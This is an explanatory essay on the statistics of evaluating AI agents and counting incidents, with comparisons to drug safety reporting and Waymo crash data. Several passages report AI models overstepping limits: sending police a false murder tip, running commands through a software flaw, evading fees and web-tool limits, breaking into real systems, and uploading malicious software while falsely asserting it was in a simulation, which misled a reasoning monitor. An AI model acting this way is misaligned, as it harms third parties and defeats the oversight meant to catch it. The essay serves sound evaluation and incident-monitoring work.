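In the example, these are the 10 runs with a large shock. Medical researchers use the same idea to compare quality of life after two treatments. They include only patients who would have survived either treatment, so differences in who died can't distort the comparison.

An ordinary run has only one agent, so nobody can see which group the run belongs to. An evaluator who sees an emergency under the bold agent doesn't know whether the cautious agent would have avoided it. One common assumption is that the bold agent would get into every emergency that the cautious one would. In the example, this fixes the number of shared emergencies at 10 per 1,000 runs. But if the evaluator didn't record the shocks, the bold agent's 10 failures could include all of the shared emergencies or none of them, so its failure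 rate in shared emergencies could be anything from 0% to 100%. More runs of the same kind would not narrow this range. Without the assumption, the two agents might have no emergencies in common.

Simulations make the problem easier, since an evaluator can run both agents from the same start with the same shocks. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent may get into an emergency on one attempt and avoid it on the next. The evaluator would need many attempts per shock to estimate how likely each agent is to get into an emergency. After a few simulated weeks, the two shops will also have different stock, debts and suppliers, which makes it hard to say that an emergency in one is the same as one in the other.

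With more than two agents, the emergencies that A and B share may differ from those that B and C share, so the pairwise results may not combine into one ranking. If the evaluator instead compares ten agents only on emergencies that all ten would have met, little may remain except disasters that no agent could avoid.

Staging the same emergency for both agents is more practical, but it can put the cautious agent in trouble it would never have got into by itself. The result matters more to a company that wants an agent to rescue failing shops than to one that will let the agent manage its own cash from the beginning.

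### Matching the number to the question

| Question | Estimand |
|---|---|
| How many failures will an agent cause if it runs the shop its own way? | Failures per run |
| How often does it get into trouble? | Entry rate |
| How does it cope with the trouble it gets into? | Share of its own emergencies handled |
| Which agent copes better with the same trouble? | Difference in success on identical staged emergencies |
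| Which agent copes better with trouble that neither would have avoided? | Difference over the emergencies both would have met |

A company deciding which agent to deploy usually needs the number of failures per run, because the agent will have the same habits once deployed. The comparison should include the effects of those habits but use many runs and random assignment to remove differences caused by luck or other people's choices. If the company's staff will choose when to use the agent, the company also needs runs with tasks and users like its own.

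Evaluators can resolve much of the dispute between counting and dividing by reporting both the entry rate and the share handled. Readers can then calculate the total and see how many emergencies the share is based on. The two rates still can't show whether the agents' emergencies were equally hard, so a claim that one agent handles emergencies better needs a staged test or good records of their severity.

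A high entry rate isn't always a fault. The human-run stores in MerchantBench had more orders go wrong than the AI-run stores largely because they sold far more, and the bold agent's extra stock might earn enough to justify a few more closures. Evaluators should therefore publish what the agent gained from the risk, such as sales or profit, next to the two rates.

Arena's new command-line score is based on failures per command, so models now score better by avoiding errors. But the score no longer shows how quickly a model recovers from an error. A model that seldom makes errors but gets stuck whenever it does could score well, and someone planning to leave an agent working overnight would want to know both how often it makes errors and how quickly it recovers.

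## Which events get noticed and reported

An evaluator can calculate how often an agent makes or recovers from errors only if somebody notices them. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and nobody at the company knew until late September. The tip is one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around token or fee requirements for data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web tool.

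### How Anthropic found the cases

Haiku's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, and one of them had a form for tips about a murder. The instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Haiku wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the dates, mostly from other news outlets. The model sent the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the police heard about it on October 7, or October 8 by Anthropic's account. Nobody noticed the tip for 72 days, and telling the police took at least nine more, a delay they called "unacceptable". Both organisations had a record of the tip during those 72 days. The police's copy was marked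 as spam and never reached an investigator, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The order of the search also affected what Anthropic found. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company began in July with transcripts of cybersecurity tests, then added other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It looked for severe incidents first and minor ones later. The review is still going on, so the number of known cases may rise even if the models behave no worse. Rijo adds that Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected, so the cases show that such incidents happen but nobody can use them to calculate a rate.

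A different investigation gives the total number of runs, so a rate can be calculated. The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful model, on a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). That rate applies only to similar exercises, but another developer could run the same test and compare results.

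The number of transcripts searched can also make a rate misleading. In a September report on more serious cases, Anthropic describes two searches for Claude models that had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The first covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents across six runs. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, so Anthropic widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Counted by run, the rate of known cases fell from about 1 in 23,500 transcripts to 1 in 69 million, mainly because the wider search included so many runs with no opportunity to break in anywhere. Its first stage flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access.

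### Why searching harder can make a developer look worse

A public record of incidents depends on one more step than an evaluator's private record, because the developer also has to disclose what it noticed:

expected disclosures = incidents × probability noticed × probability disclosed

Suppose two developers run their models equally often.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 25 | 50 |
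| Share noticed | 80% | 10% |
| Incidents noticed | 20 | 5 |
| Share of those disclosed | 100% | 40% |
| Incidents disclosed | 20 | 2 |

Developer A has half as many real incidents as developer B but ten times as many in the news. If customers or regulators judge developers by the number of incidents in the news, A would benefit from no longer looking for its own incidents.

Companies don't always disclose incidents unprompted. Google's Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May 2026. Google did not disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it, according to a report in The Verge that Bot Mutiny relays. Victims can't be relied on to report incidents either, because they may not notice them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that none of the organisations affected by Anthropic's first three break-ins had detected them before Anthropic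 contacted them.

Developers can make their counts easier to interpret by publishing how many transcripts they searched, how they chose them, and how well the search finds incidents they already know about. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring, but four is a small number and the company already knew what those incidents looked like.

### What drug regulators learn from volunteers' reports

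Drug regulators have worked with records like these for decades. Once a medicine is on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers report harm they suspect it caused, which is called spontaneous reporting. The reports don't show how many people took the drug, or how many had the same reaction and never reported it. Sales figures can help estimate the number of users, but not the number of unreported reactions.

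Publicity can change the number of reports about a drug without any change in the drug. People who read about a side effect are more likely to connect their own symptoms with it and report them. In 2008, for example, New Zealand's monitoring centre received a large number of complaints about a thyroid tablet after newspapers and television covered a change in its inactive ingredients, although the active ingredient was the same.

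Since they lack a denominator, regulators often compare reports with other reports. A standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to a particular reaction, b is the number of other reports about the drug, and c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. If liver injury accounts for 20 of 200 reports about one drug and 1,000 of 50,000 reports about the rest, the shares are 10% and 2%, so the ratio is 5.

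If doctors report only a tenth of everything that goes wrong with the drug, a and b shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. But the ratio can be distorted when people report one reaction more readily than others. If a news story about liver injury prompts 40 more reports of it, the drug's share becomes 60 of 240, or 25%, and the ratio rises to 12.5 even though no more patients have been hurt.

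A high ratio is a reason to investigate. It doesn't show that the drug caused the injuries or how many of its users will suffer one, so researchers can't use it to rank drugs by safety. For that, they need medical records or trials that also count people who were unharmed. A few detailed reports can still be persuasive evidence that a drug caused a reaction, especially if the reaction is otherwise very rare, or if it stops when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient starts again.

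AI logs often show more directly what happened, so establishing that Haiku sent the tip doesn't require a ratio. Comparing the mix of incidents that two developers disclose would cancel out differences in their overall diligence only if each developer searched equally hard for every kind of incident. Anthropic looked for severe incidents first, so its mix depends partly on how much of the search is complete.

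### Separating harm per use from total harm

Researchers who study AI incidents have tried to supply the missing denominator. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, start from a question of the form "among these people or conversations that met this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events were there in this period?" They then estimate the total harm H and the exposure E in two periods, and calculate

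change in harm per exposure = (H₂/H₁) / (E₂/E₁)

If exposure is growing, a trend is called escalating when harm per exposure rises and mitigating when it falls. If exposure is shrinking, the corresponding labels are concentrating and receding. A trend gets no label when the evidence can't support even an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Their main example is conversations that people in the US have with a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is a reply that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The last two rows of the table count matching entries in two public databases, which rely mainly on news reports.

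| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Entries in the OECD's incident monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |

Total harm grew by about two-thirds, according to the estimates, while each conversation became safer. From the databases alone, the problem appears to have grown six to ten times worse. Many of the entries were not separate events. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories about chatbots from the OECD results, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

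The estimates rest heavily on one company's figures rather than on a count of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to the American users of all chatbots. The harmful share also comes from OpenAI's assessments of its own models, which imply that roughly 60% of replies were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore extends OpenAI's reported improvement to the whole industry, in a period when OpenAI's share of users dropped from about 80% to 60%. OpenAI made those assessments on conversations it described as challenging, so the totals are too high if its models respond better in ordinary ones.

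Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than totals because a constant bias cancels out. If a source captures a share q₁ of the harm in the first period and q₂ in the second, then

recorded change = true change × q₂/q₁

The bias disappears if q stays the same, but publicity tends to raise q. Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide were attracting attention during these years, which is a good reason to distrust the growth in database entries. The estimates based on OpenAI's data avoid that problem but would be wrong if its models improved more than its rivals' did. Mengesha and colleagues used rough guesses at the uncertainty in each total to estimate a 59% probability that the trend is mitigating, 10% that it is escalating and 32% that it can't be classified.

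### Reading the logs systematically

Evaluators who have complete logs don't need to wait for someone to complain. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that evaluators should study what went into a run and what the agent did, as well as the final result. They recommend four steps:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Check that the logs contain what a reader needs, including all the agent's instructions.
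3. Write a rubric for recognising the behaviour, and have people check the resulting labels on logs that nobody used to write it.
4. Compare how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs.

The purpose determines which mistakes matter. Someone looking for cases in which an agent deleted a database should concentrate on not missing any, because there will be few enough false alarms to throw out by hand. Someone estimating how often a behaviour occurs has to know about both missed cases and false alarms. The second step is easy to neglect. In the case of the police tip, a reader without the instructions couldn't have told whether the model had broken a rule or found a gap in the rules.

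Kirgis and colleagues demonstrated the approach on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle a simulated airline's customers. They first developed a rubric from tasks that almost every agent failed, or that the more capable agents failed more often. Language models then judged whether agents had been unfairly marked wrong, and the researchers checked each question by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

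Those figures put the agents' average score on the faulty tasks at only 1.6%. This is good evidence that the faults caused failures, but the low average also reflects that the search began with suspicious failures. A rubric developed that way is less likely to catch faults that let agents pass when they shouldn't.

The logs also contained behaviour that was not visible in the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same score, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy roughly four times as often as Gemini. The comparison is fairly sound because both models faced the same 13 tasks with pushy customers.

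Using language models to read logs is expensive because they must read millions of words several times. It also brings back some of the problems that log analysis is supposed to solve. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly for thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent may still read logs competently.

That is plausible for conspicuous behaviour, but an agent's own explanations can mislead the person or model reading them. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have caught every break-in except the most worrying one. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository but kept asserting that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Searches can also fail when agents write too little. The AI Village team's search for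 lies could find only those that an agent had admitted in its reasoning. In both cases the chance of detection depends on the system being judged, so using the same monitor for every system doesn't make the comparison fair.

*Transect* warns that evaluators have a lot of freedom in choosing the judge model, rubric and unit of analysis, and that a series of reasonable-looking decisions can lead to a finding nobody else can reproduce. The software records those choices and links each label to the part of the log it came from. It can also ask one judge several times or consult several judges, but its developers stress that agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right.

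In one example, a research run produced 13 million tokens, 89% of them from 79 subagents working for the main agent. Someone who read only the main agent's log would have missed most of the activity. Even *Transect*'s built-in labels for subagents describe the tasks the main agent assigned, which may differ from what the subagents did.

### Estimating how many events everyone missed

Two reviewers who read the same logs independently can estimate how many events neither of them found. Suppose the first finds 40 events, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's events. If that reviewer finds half of all events, then 30 is half of the total, which must be 60:

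estimated total = (n₁ × n₂)/m = (40 × 30)/20 = 60

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of events the two reviewers found, and m is the number they both found. Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different events, so about 10 are missing. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Chance alone makes the estimated total uncertain by about 10 either way, although the true total can't be below 50.

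The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same events. If neither reviewer opened the subagents' logs, and those logs contain another 40 events, the true total is 100 but the calculation still gives 60.

Something similar happens when some events are easier to notice than others, even if the reviewers work separately and read everything. Suppose 30 events are obvious and each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding each one, while 70 are subtle and the chance is 10%. Each reviewer finds 34 on average, and about 25 are on both lists. The estimated total is 46 when the true total is 100, so the reviewers would think they had missed about 3 events when they had missed 57.

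False alarms make the estimate too high instead. If 10 of the first reviewer's 40 events weren't real, and the second reviewer's list was accurate, the correct calculation would be 30 × 30/20 = 45. Reviewers should therefore agree on which events are genuine before they compare lists, and calculate a separate total for each AI system, because one system's mistakes may be easier to spot than another's. A person and a program make a better pair of reviewers than two copies of the same language model, which will probably miss the same events.

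### When most flags are false

Real deployments produce too many conversations for people to read, so evaluators use an automatic classifier to flag suspicious ones. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In a million conversations, the results would be:

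| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour occurred | 100 | 90 |
| Behaviour did not occur | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are real. The classifier flags about 1% of conversations, 100 times the true rate. An evaluator who knows the sensitivity and specificity can correct for this:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

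With these numbers, that is (0.010089 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

For rare behaviour, the correction depends on knowing the specificity very precisely. If the evaluator believed it was 99.01% instead of 99%, the estimated rate would more than double, to 2.1 in 10,000, and at 98.9% the estimate would be negative. Measuring the specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point would take nearly 4 million conversations that people had already checked and found harmless.

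Comparing systems by how often they are flagged is no more reliable. A second system that misbehaved three times as often would have 1.03% of its conversations flagged, compared with 1.01% for the first. Their order would reverse if the classifier wrongly flagged the first system slightly more often because of its writing style.

Checking the flags by hand works better. Reviewers who read all 10,089 would find the 90 real cases, and dividing by the sensitivity of 0.9 would give the correct total of 100. A second classifier can reduce the number of flags they have to read. If it had the same accuracy and made its errors independently, it would keep 81 of the real cases and about 100 of the false ones, so 45% of the remaining flags would be real. The evaluator would then have to divide by the combined sensitivity of 0.81 instead of 0.9.

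Sensitivity is harder to measure, because the classifier's misses are among the conversations it didn't flag. In this example only about 1 in 99,000 of those is a miss, so reading a random sample would probably turn up none. Evaluators can instead plant known cases and count how many the classifier catches, but planted cases may be easier to recognise than real ones.

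## What a handful of events, or none, can show

A random sample that turns up no failures still limits how common they can be. Suppose an evaluator reads n conversations and finds no failure in any of them. If each conversation has the same chance p of containing one, and the conversations are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can rule out every p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

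(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n tries, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. That is 3% for 100 tries and 0.3% for 1,000. With one failure the 3 becomes 4.7, with two it becomes 6.3, and with three it becomes 7.8.

Observing no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but does not estimate it. If one system has no failures in 60 tries and another has none in 600, their upper limits are 5% and 0.5%, but the second is lower only because that system was tested more. The limit is still useful to an evaluator who would otherwise give no assessment. It is too low if failures cluster, for instance because one user supplied many of the conversations.

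### Three figures for one chatbot

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used the rule to assess Ash, a mental-health support chatbot built by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six researchers. The researchers sampled 20,000 real conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, and looked for ones about suicide or self-harm in which the user got no crisis resources, such as a helpline number.

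A language model assessed each conversation four times and flagged 800 conversations. Ash's separate safety classifier had detected 456 of those. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed that 80 involved suicide or self-harm. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80, and the 3 in which it failed to were all about self-harm. Clinicians also reviewed a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations.

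| Group | Conversations | Failures found | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those the judge flagged | 800 | 3 | Rate of 0.38% |
| Those it flagged only once or twice in four readings | 318 | 0 | Upper bound of 0.94% |
| Random sample | 600 | 0 | Upper bound of 0.50% |

The 0.38% is an observed rate among suspicious conversations, and it leaves out any failure that the judge didn't flag. It also mixes two rules, because the team included a conversation in September if at least one of four readings flagged it, but required three flags in December. All three failures had at least three flags, so applying the December rule to both months leaves 482 conversations and raises the rate to 0.62%.

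The 0.94% is a check on whether that stricter rule would miss failures by ignoring conversations with only one or two flags. In September, the rule would have missed none.

Only the 0.50% covers all conversations, flagged or not, and it is easily misread as the risk to a user in crisis. Just 6 of the 600 conversations involved suicide or self-harm, and the other 594 gave Ash no opportunity to fail. Ash offered crisis resources in all six, but a chatbot that failed 39% of such users would still have a 5% chance of no failures in six conversations. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations involved suicide or self-harm, as in the random sample, there were about 200 such conversations, and the three known failures give a rough estimate of 1.5% for the risk to a user in crisis.

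The random sample was also unlikely to include any of the three failures the team already knew about. A sample of 600 from 20,000 conversations has a 91% chance of missing all three.

Stamatis and colleagues also used the six cases to test the judge, which had flagged all of them. That result is compatible with a judge that catches only 54% of cases, and at that rate they estimate about 5.5 failures in total instead of 3. The estimate assumes that the judge catches failures as often as it catches other cases. One user had described self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours, and the safety classifier did not trigger when the user later wrote only in the code. Ash might handle such conversations worst, and the judge might miss them too.

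### Comparing two small counts

Suppose agent A has 9 serious failures and agent B has 3 over the same running time. If the two agents really fail equally often, each of the 12 failures is as likely to be A's as B's, like the toss of a coin. The chance that A gets at least 9 is

(220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/2¹² = 299/4,096 = 7.3%

where the numbers on top count the ways of getting 9, 10, 11 and 12 heads. The evaluator would have been just as struck by a gap in B's disfavour, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, about 0.15. Equally reliable agents would produce a gap this large roughly one time in seven.

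| A's events | B's events | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

If two systems run for the same amount of time and one fails three times as often as the other, it takes about 20 failures in total before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level. If their running times differ, equal failure rates would not give equal counts. A system with three-quarters of the combined running time would then have 9 of 12 failures on average.

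A p-value of 0.15 doesn't show that the agents are equally reliable. The 95% interval for the ratio of their failure rates runs from 0.75 to 17, so A could be slightly better than B or many times worse. Reporting "no significant difference" without the interval hides the fact that the trial could have detected only a large difference.

### Stopping after something striking

An evaluator may want to end an open-ended trial as soon as something dramatic happens. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of deleting a customer's data in any run, and the evaluator stops after the first run in which it does. If that is the fifth run, the observed rate is one in five. Over many such trials, the average observed rate is

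−p × ln(p)/(1 − p)

which is 8% when p is 2%, four times too high. With a number of runs fixed in advance, the average would be right. An evaluator who must stop at an event can decide beforehand to stop at the fifth, say, and then divide 4 by one less than the number of runs. This removes the bias.

Stopping early distorts comparisons as well. If an evaluator tests two identical agents for a difference five times during a trial, each time at the 5% level, and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. Medical trials that allow testing before the end set a stricter threshold for each test, such as 1.6% for five equally spaced tests.

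A developer can make the opposite mistake by choosing a stretch without failures after the fact. Suppose a system fails ten times at random moments in 1,000 hours, a rate of one failure per 100 hours. Its longest stretch without a failure has a 30% chance of exceeding 300 hours. Applying the rule of three to such a stretch would give an upper bound below the system's actual failure rate. The bound is valid only if the start and length of the test don't depend on when the failures happened.

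### Searching many kinds of event

A long log contains many things to count. If an evaluator compares two identical agents on 20 independent kinds of event, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The chance of a false positive is somewhat lower with small counts, because the exact test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six events. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons the threshold is 0.25%, and even nine events against none would not pass.

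An evaluator can make many comparisons without running 20 separate tests. Someone who notices in the logs that one agent invented a phone number, and then counts invented phone numbers, has in effect searched every kind of event that might have caught their eye. Nobody can count those kinds, so there is no correct number to divide the significance threshold by. This is another reason to test a hypothesis found this way on new runs.

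### How many miles without a death

Driverless cars have the longest record of comparisons that adjust for exposure. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, worked out how far such cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took the US death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as the human benchmark. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile and C is the confidence required, the number of miles n without a death must satisfy

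1 − (1 − F)ⁿ = C

so

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − F)

With a confidence level C of 95% and a failure rate F of 0.0000000109 per mile, the required number of failure-free miles, n, is 275 million. The rule of three gives the same figure, as 3 divided by F. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Cars that are safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

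Stronger claims need far more driving, and claims about commoner events need less:

| What the miles should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than that of human drivers, after no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it matches the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
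| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters less for these figures because the 275 million miles don't depend on the bell curve, and the tests in the other two rows would involve nearly 100 deaths each, enough for the curve to work well.

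A more basic objection is that engineers already know something about a car before they put it on the road. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes later work on how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose they are 90% sure that a car has a tenth of the human death rate, and think there is a 10% chance that it only matches human drivers. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 96% sure of the lower rate. Most of that confidence comes from the earlier evidence, so the conclusion is only as reliable as that evidence.

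### Disengagements

Because crashes are rare, people have looked for something commoner to count. California's disengagement reports list how often self-driving test cars left automated mode, either because the technology failed or because the test driver took over for safety, along with the miles driven. Dividing one by the other looks like a fair comparison between companies, but the result combines several things:

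disengagements per mile = difficult situations per mile × probability of a takeover × probability that the company counts it

Each company chooses its own roads, so one testing in central San Francisco meets more difficult situations than one testing in a quiet suburb. Each company also trains its own drivers. If two companies ran identical cars on identical streets, but one told its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt and the other told them to wait until a collision looked likely, the first would report many more disengagements. Companies also have to judge which takeovers were needed for safety. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse a takeover afterwards to work out whether the car would have crashed without it, and the answer depends on each developer's own simulation.

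If a company keeps its routes and instructions constant, a falling disengagement rate may still help it track its own progress, but differences in the rate between companies mostly reflect how they test.

### Waymo and human drivers

Crashes are a better basis for comparison, though still a difficult one. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published crash data for 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares the number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance.

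| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three events can be convincing when so many more were expected, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from roughly 85% to 99%. The large amount of human driving adds little precision. Waymo illustrates this with its 34 airbag crashes over an earlier 71 million miles. Once the human sample exceeds 100 million miles, enlarging it barely changes the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from those 34 crashes.

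The same table of results shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes in three cities, since Waymo had none there. Those three results differ greatly in strength:

| City | Waymo miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Chance of none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | Under 1 in 10,000 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

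To make the comparison fair, Waymo uses crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways. It weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo does not adjust for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

Crash rates also need to be in the same unit to be comparable. US drivers have 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. A company's own record counts each of its vehicles that crashes. Comparing that count with the 1.9 figure would make a fleet with an average record look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers.

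Waymo must report even minor contact, while people never tell the police about roughly 32% of injury crashes. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The rates for airbag and serious-injury crashes are not corrected in this way, which probably makes those comparisons slightly too favourable to human drivers.

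None of this settles the question about deaths. Waymo has now driven nearly the 275 million miles that RAND calculated, but that figure assumes that no deaths occur and that the benchmark is the national death rate. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistical test and does not report fatal crashes separately.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled unreported crashes differently, by reading companies' descriptions of 736 incidents up to December 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%.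 They admit that the judgement is subjective, but they counted doubtful cases against the cars.

In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers. That figure was based on 2 crashes in about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, and the true rate could have been anywhere from about 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles there, and its injury crash rate is 84% below the human benchmark.

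The breakdown by type of crash shows how searching through small counts could produce a false headline. Of 12 overlapping types, only crashes with cyclists had a higher rate for Waymo than for human drivers. The rate was 19% higher because Waymo had 3 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 2.5. In Waymo's later and larger record, which covers only crashes with injuries, there were 9 with cyclists against an expected 65. Waymo also had no fatal crashes in the institute's data, but at the human rate there was a one-in-three chance of having none. The four types in which the interval showed a clear reduction would all still show one after a Bonferroni correction for 12 comparisons.

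Teoh and colleagues also found that nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes were empty. Crashes caused only property damage 81% of the time when the Waymo car was empty, compared with 55% when it was occupied. Waymo's injury figures are therefore low partly because there were fewer people to hurt. This benefits the public, unless empty taxis add to traffic, but it is not better driving. Airbag crashes, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the Waymo car, fell just as much.

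The human benchmark is harder to agree on. For injury crashes per million miles, the institute's figures are 1.33 in Phoenix, 1.73 in Los Angeles and 1.27 in San Francisco, while Waymo's are 1.95, 2.49 and 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains almost the whole gap in the first two cities, but in San Francisco Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times the institute's after the correction. The rest of the gap probably reflects geography, since the institute averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive. If the institute's benchmark were corrected in the same way and used instead, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be about 64% rather than 90%. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than either benchmark, but the size of the reduction there depends heavily on which streets count as comparable.

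Being safer than the average driver is also a limited claim, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The claim doesn't extend to other companies either. The institute counted 41 driverless crashes for Cruise, a rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, and 64 for Waymo, but only Waymo published enough mileage to calculate a rate. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' caveat that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

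### Rare failures of language models

Developers of language models face RAND's problem when they try to measure a failure that seldom happens. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives an example from computer security. A program that checks a password should take the same time whether or not the guess is nearly right, since otherwise an attacker can learn from the delay. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write the safe version of this check, and wanted to know whether the training had made the unsafe version rarer.

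In 2,000 attempts, each model typically produced no unsafe code. The rule of three then gives both models the same upper bound of 0.15% on the rate of unsafe code, so the results don't show whether the training worked. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to tell the models apart.

To estimate a failure rate to within 20% of its true value at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs to see (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures, whatever the rate. If the rate is p, that takes about 96/p attempts. To have an 80% chance of showing that one system fails half as often as another, the evaluator needs about 47/p attempts from each, where p is the higher of the two rates.

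| True failure rate | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing any failure | To estimate the rate within 20% | To detect a halving, per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9,600 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 | 470,000 |
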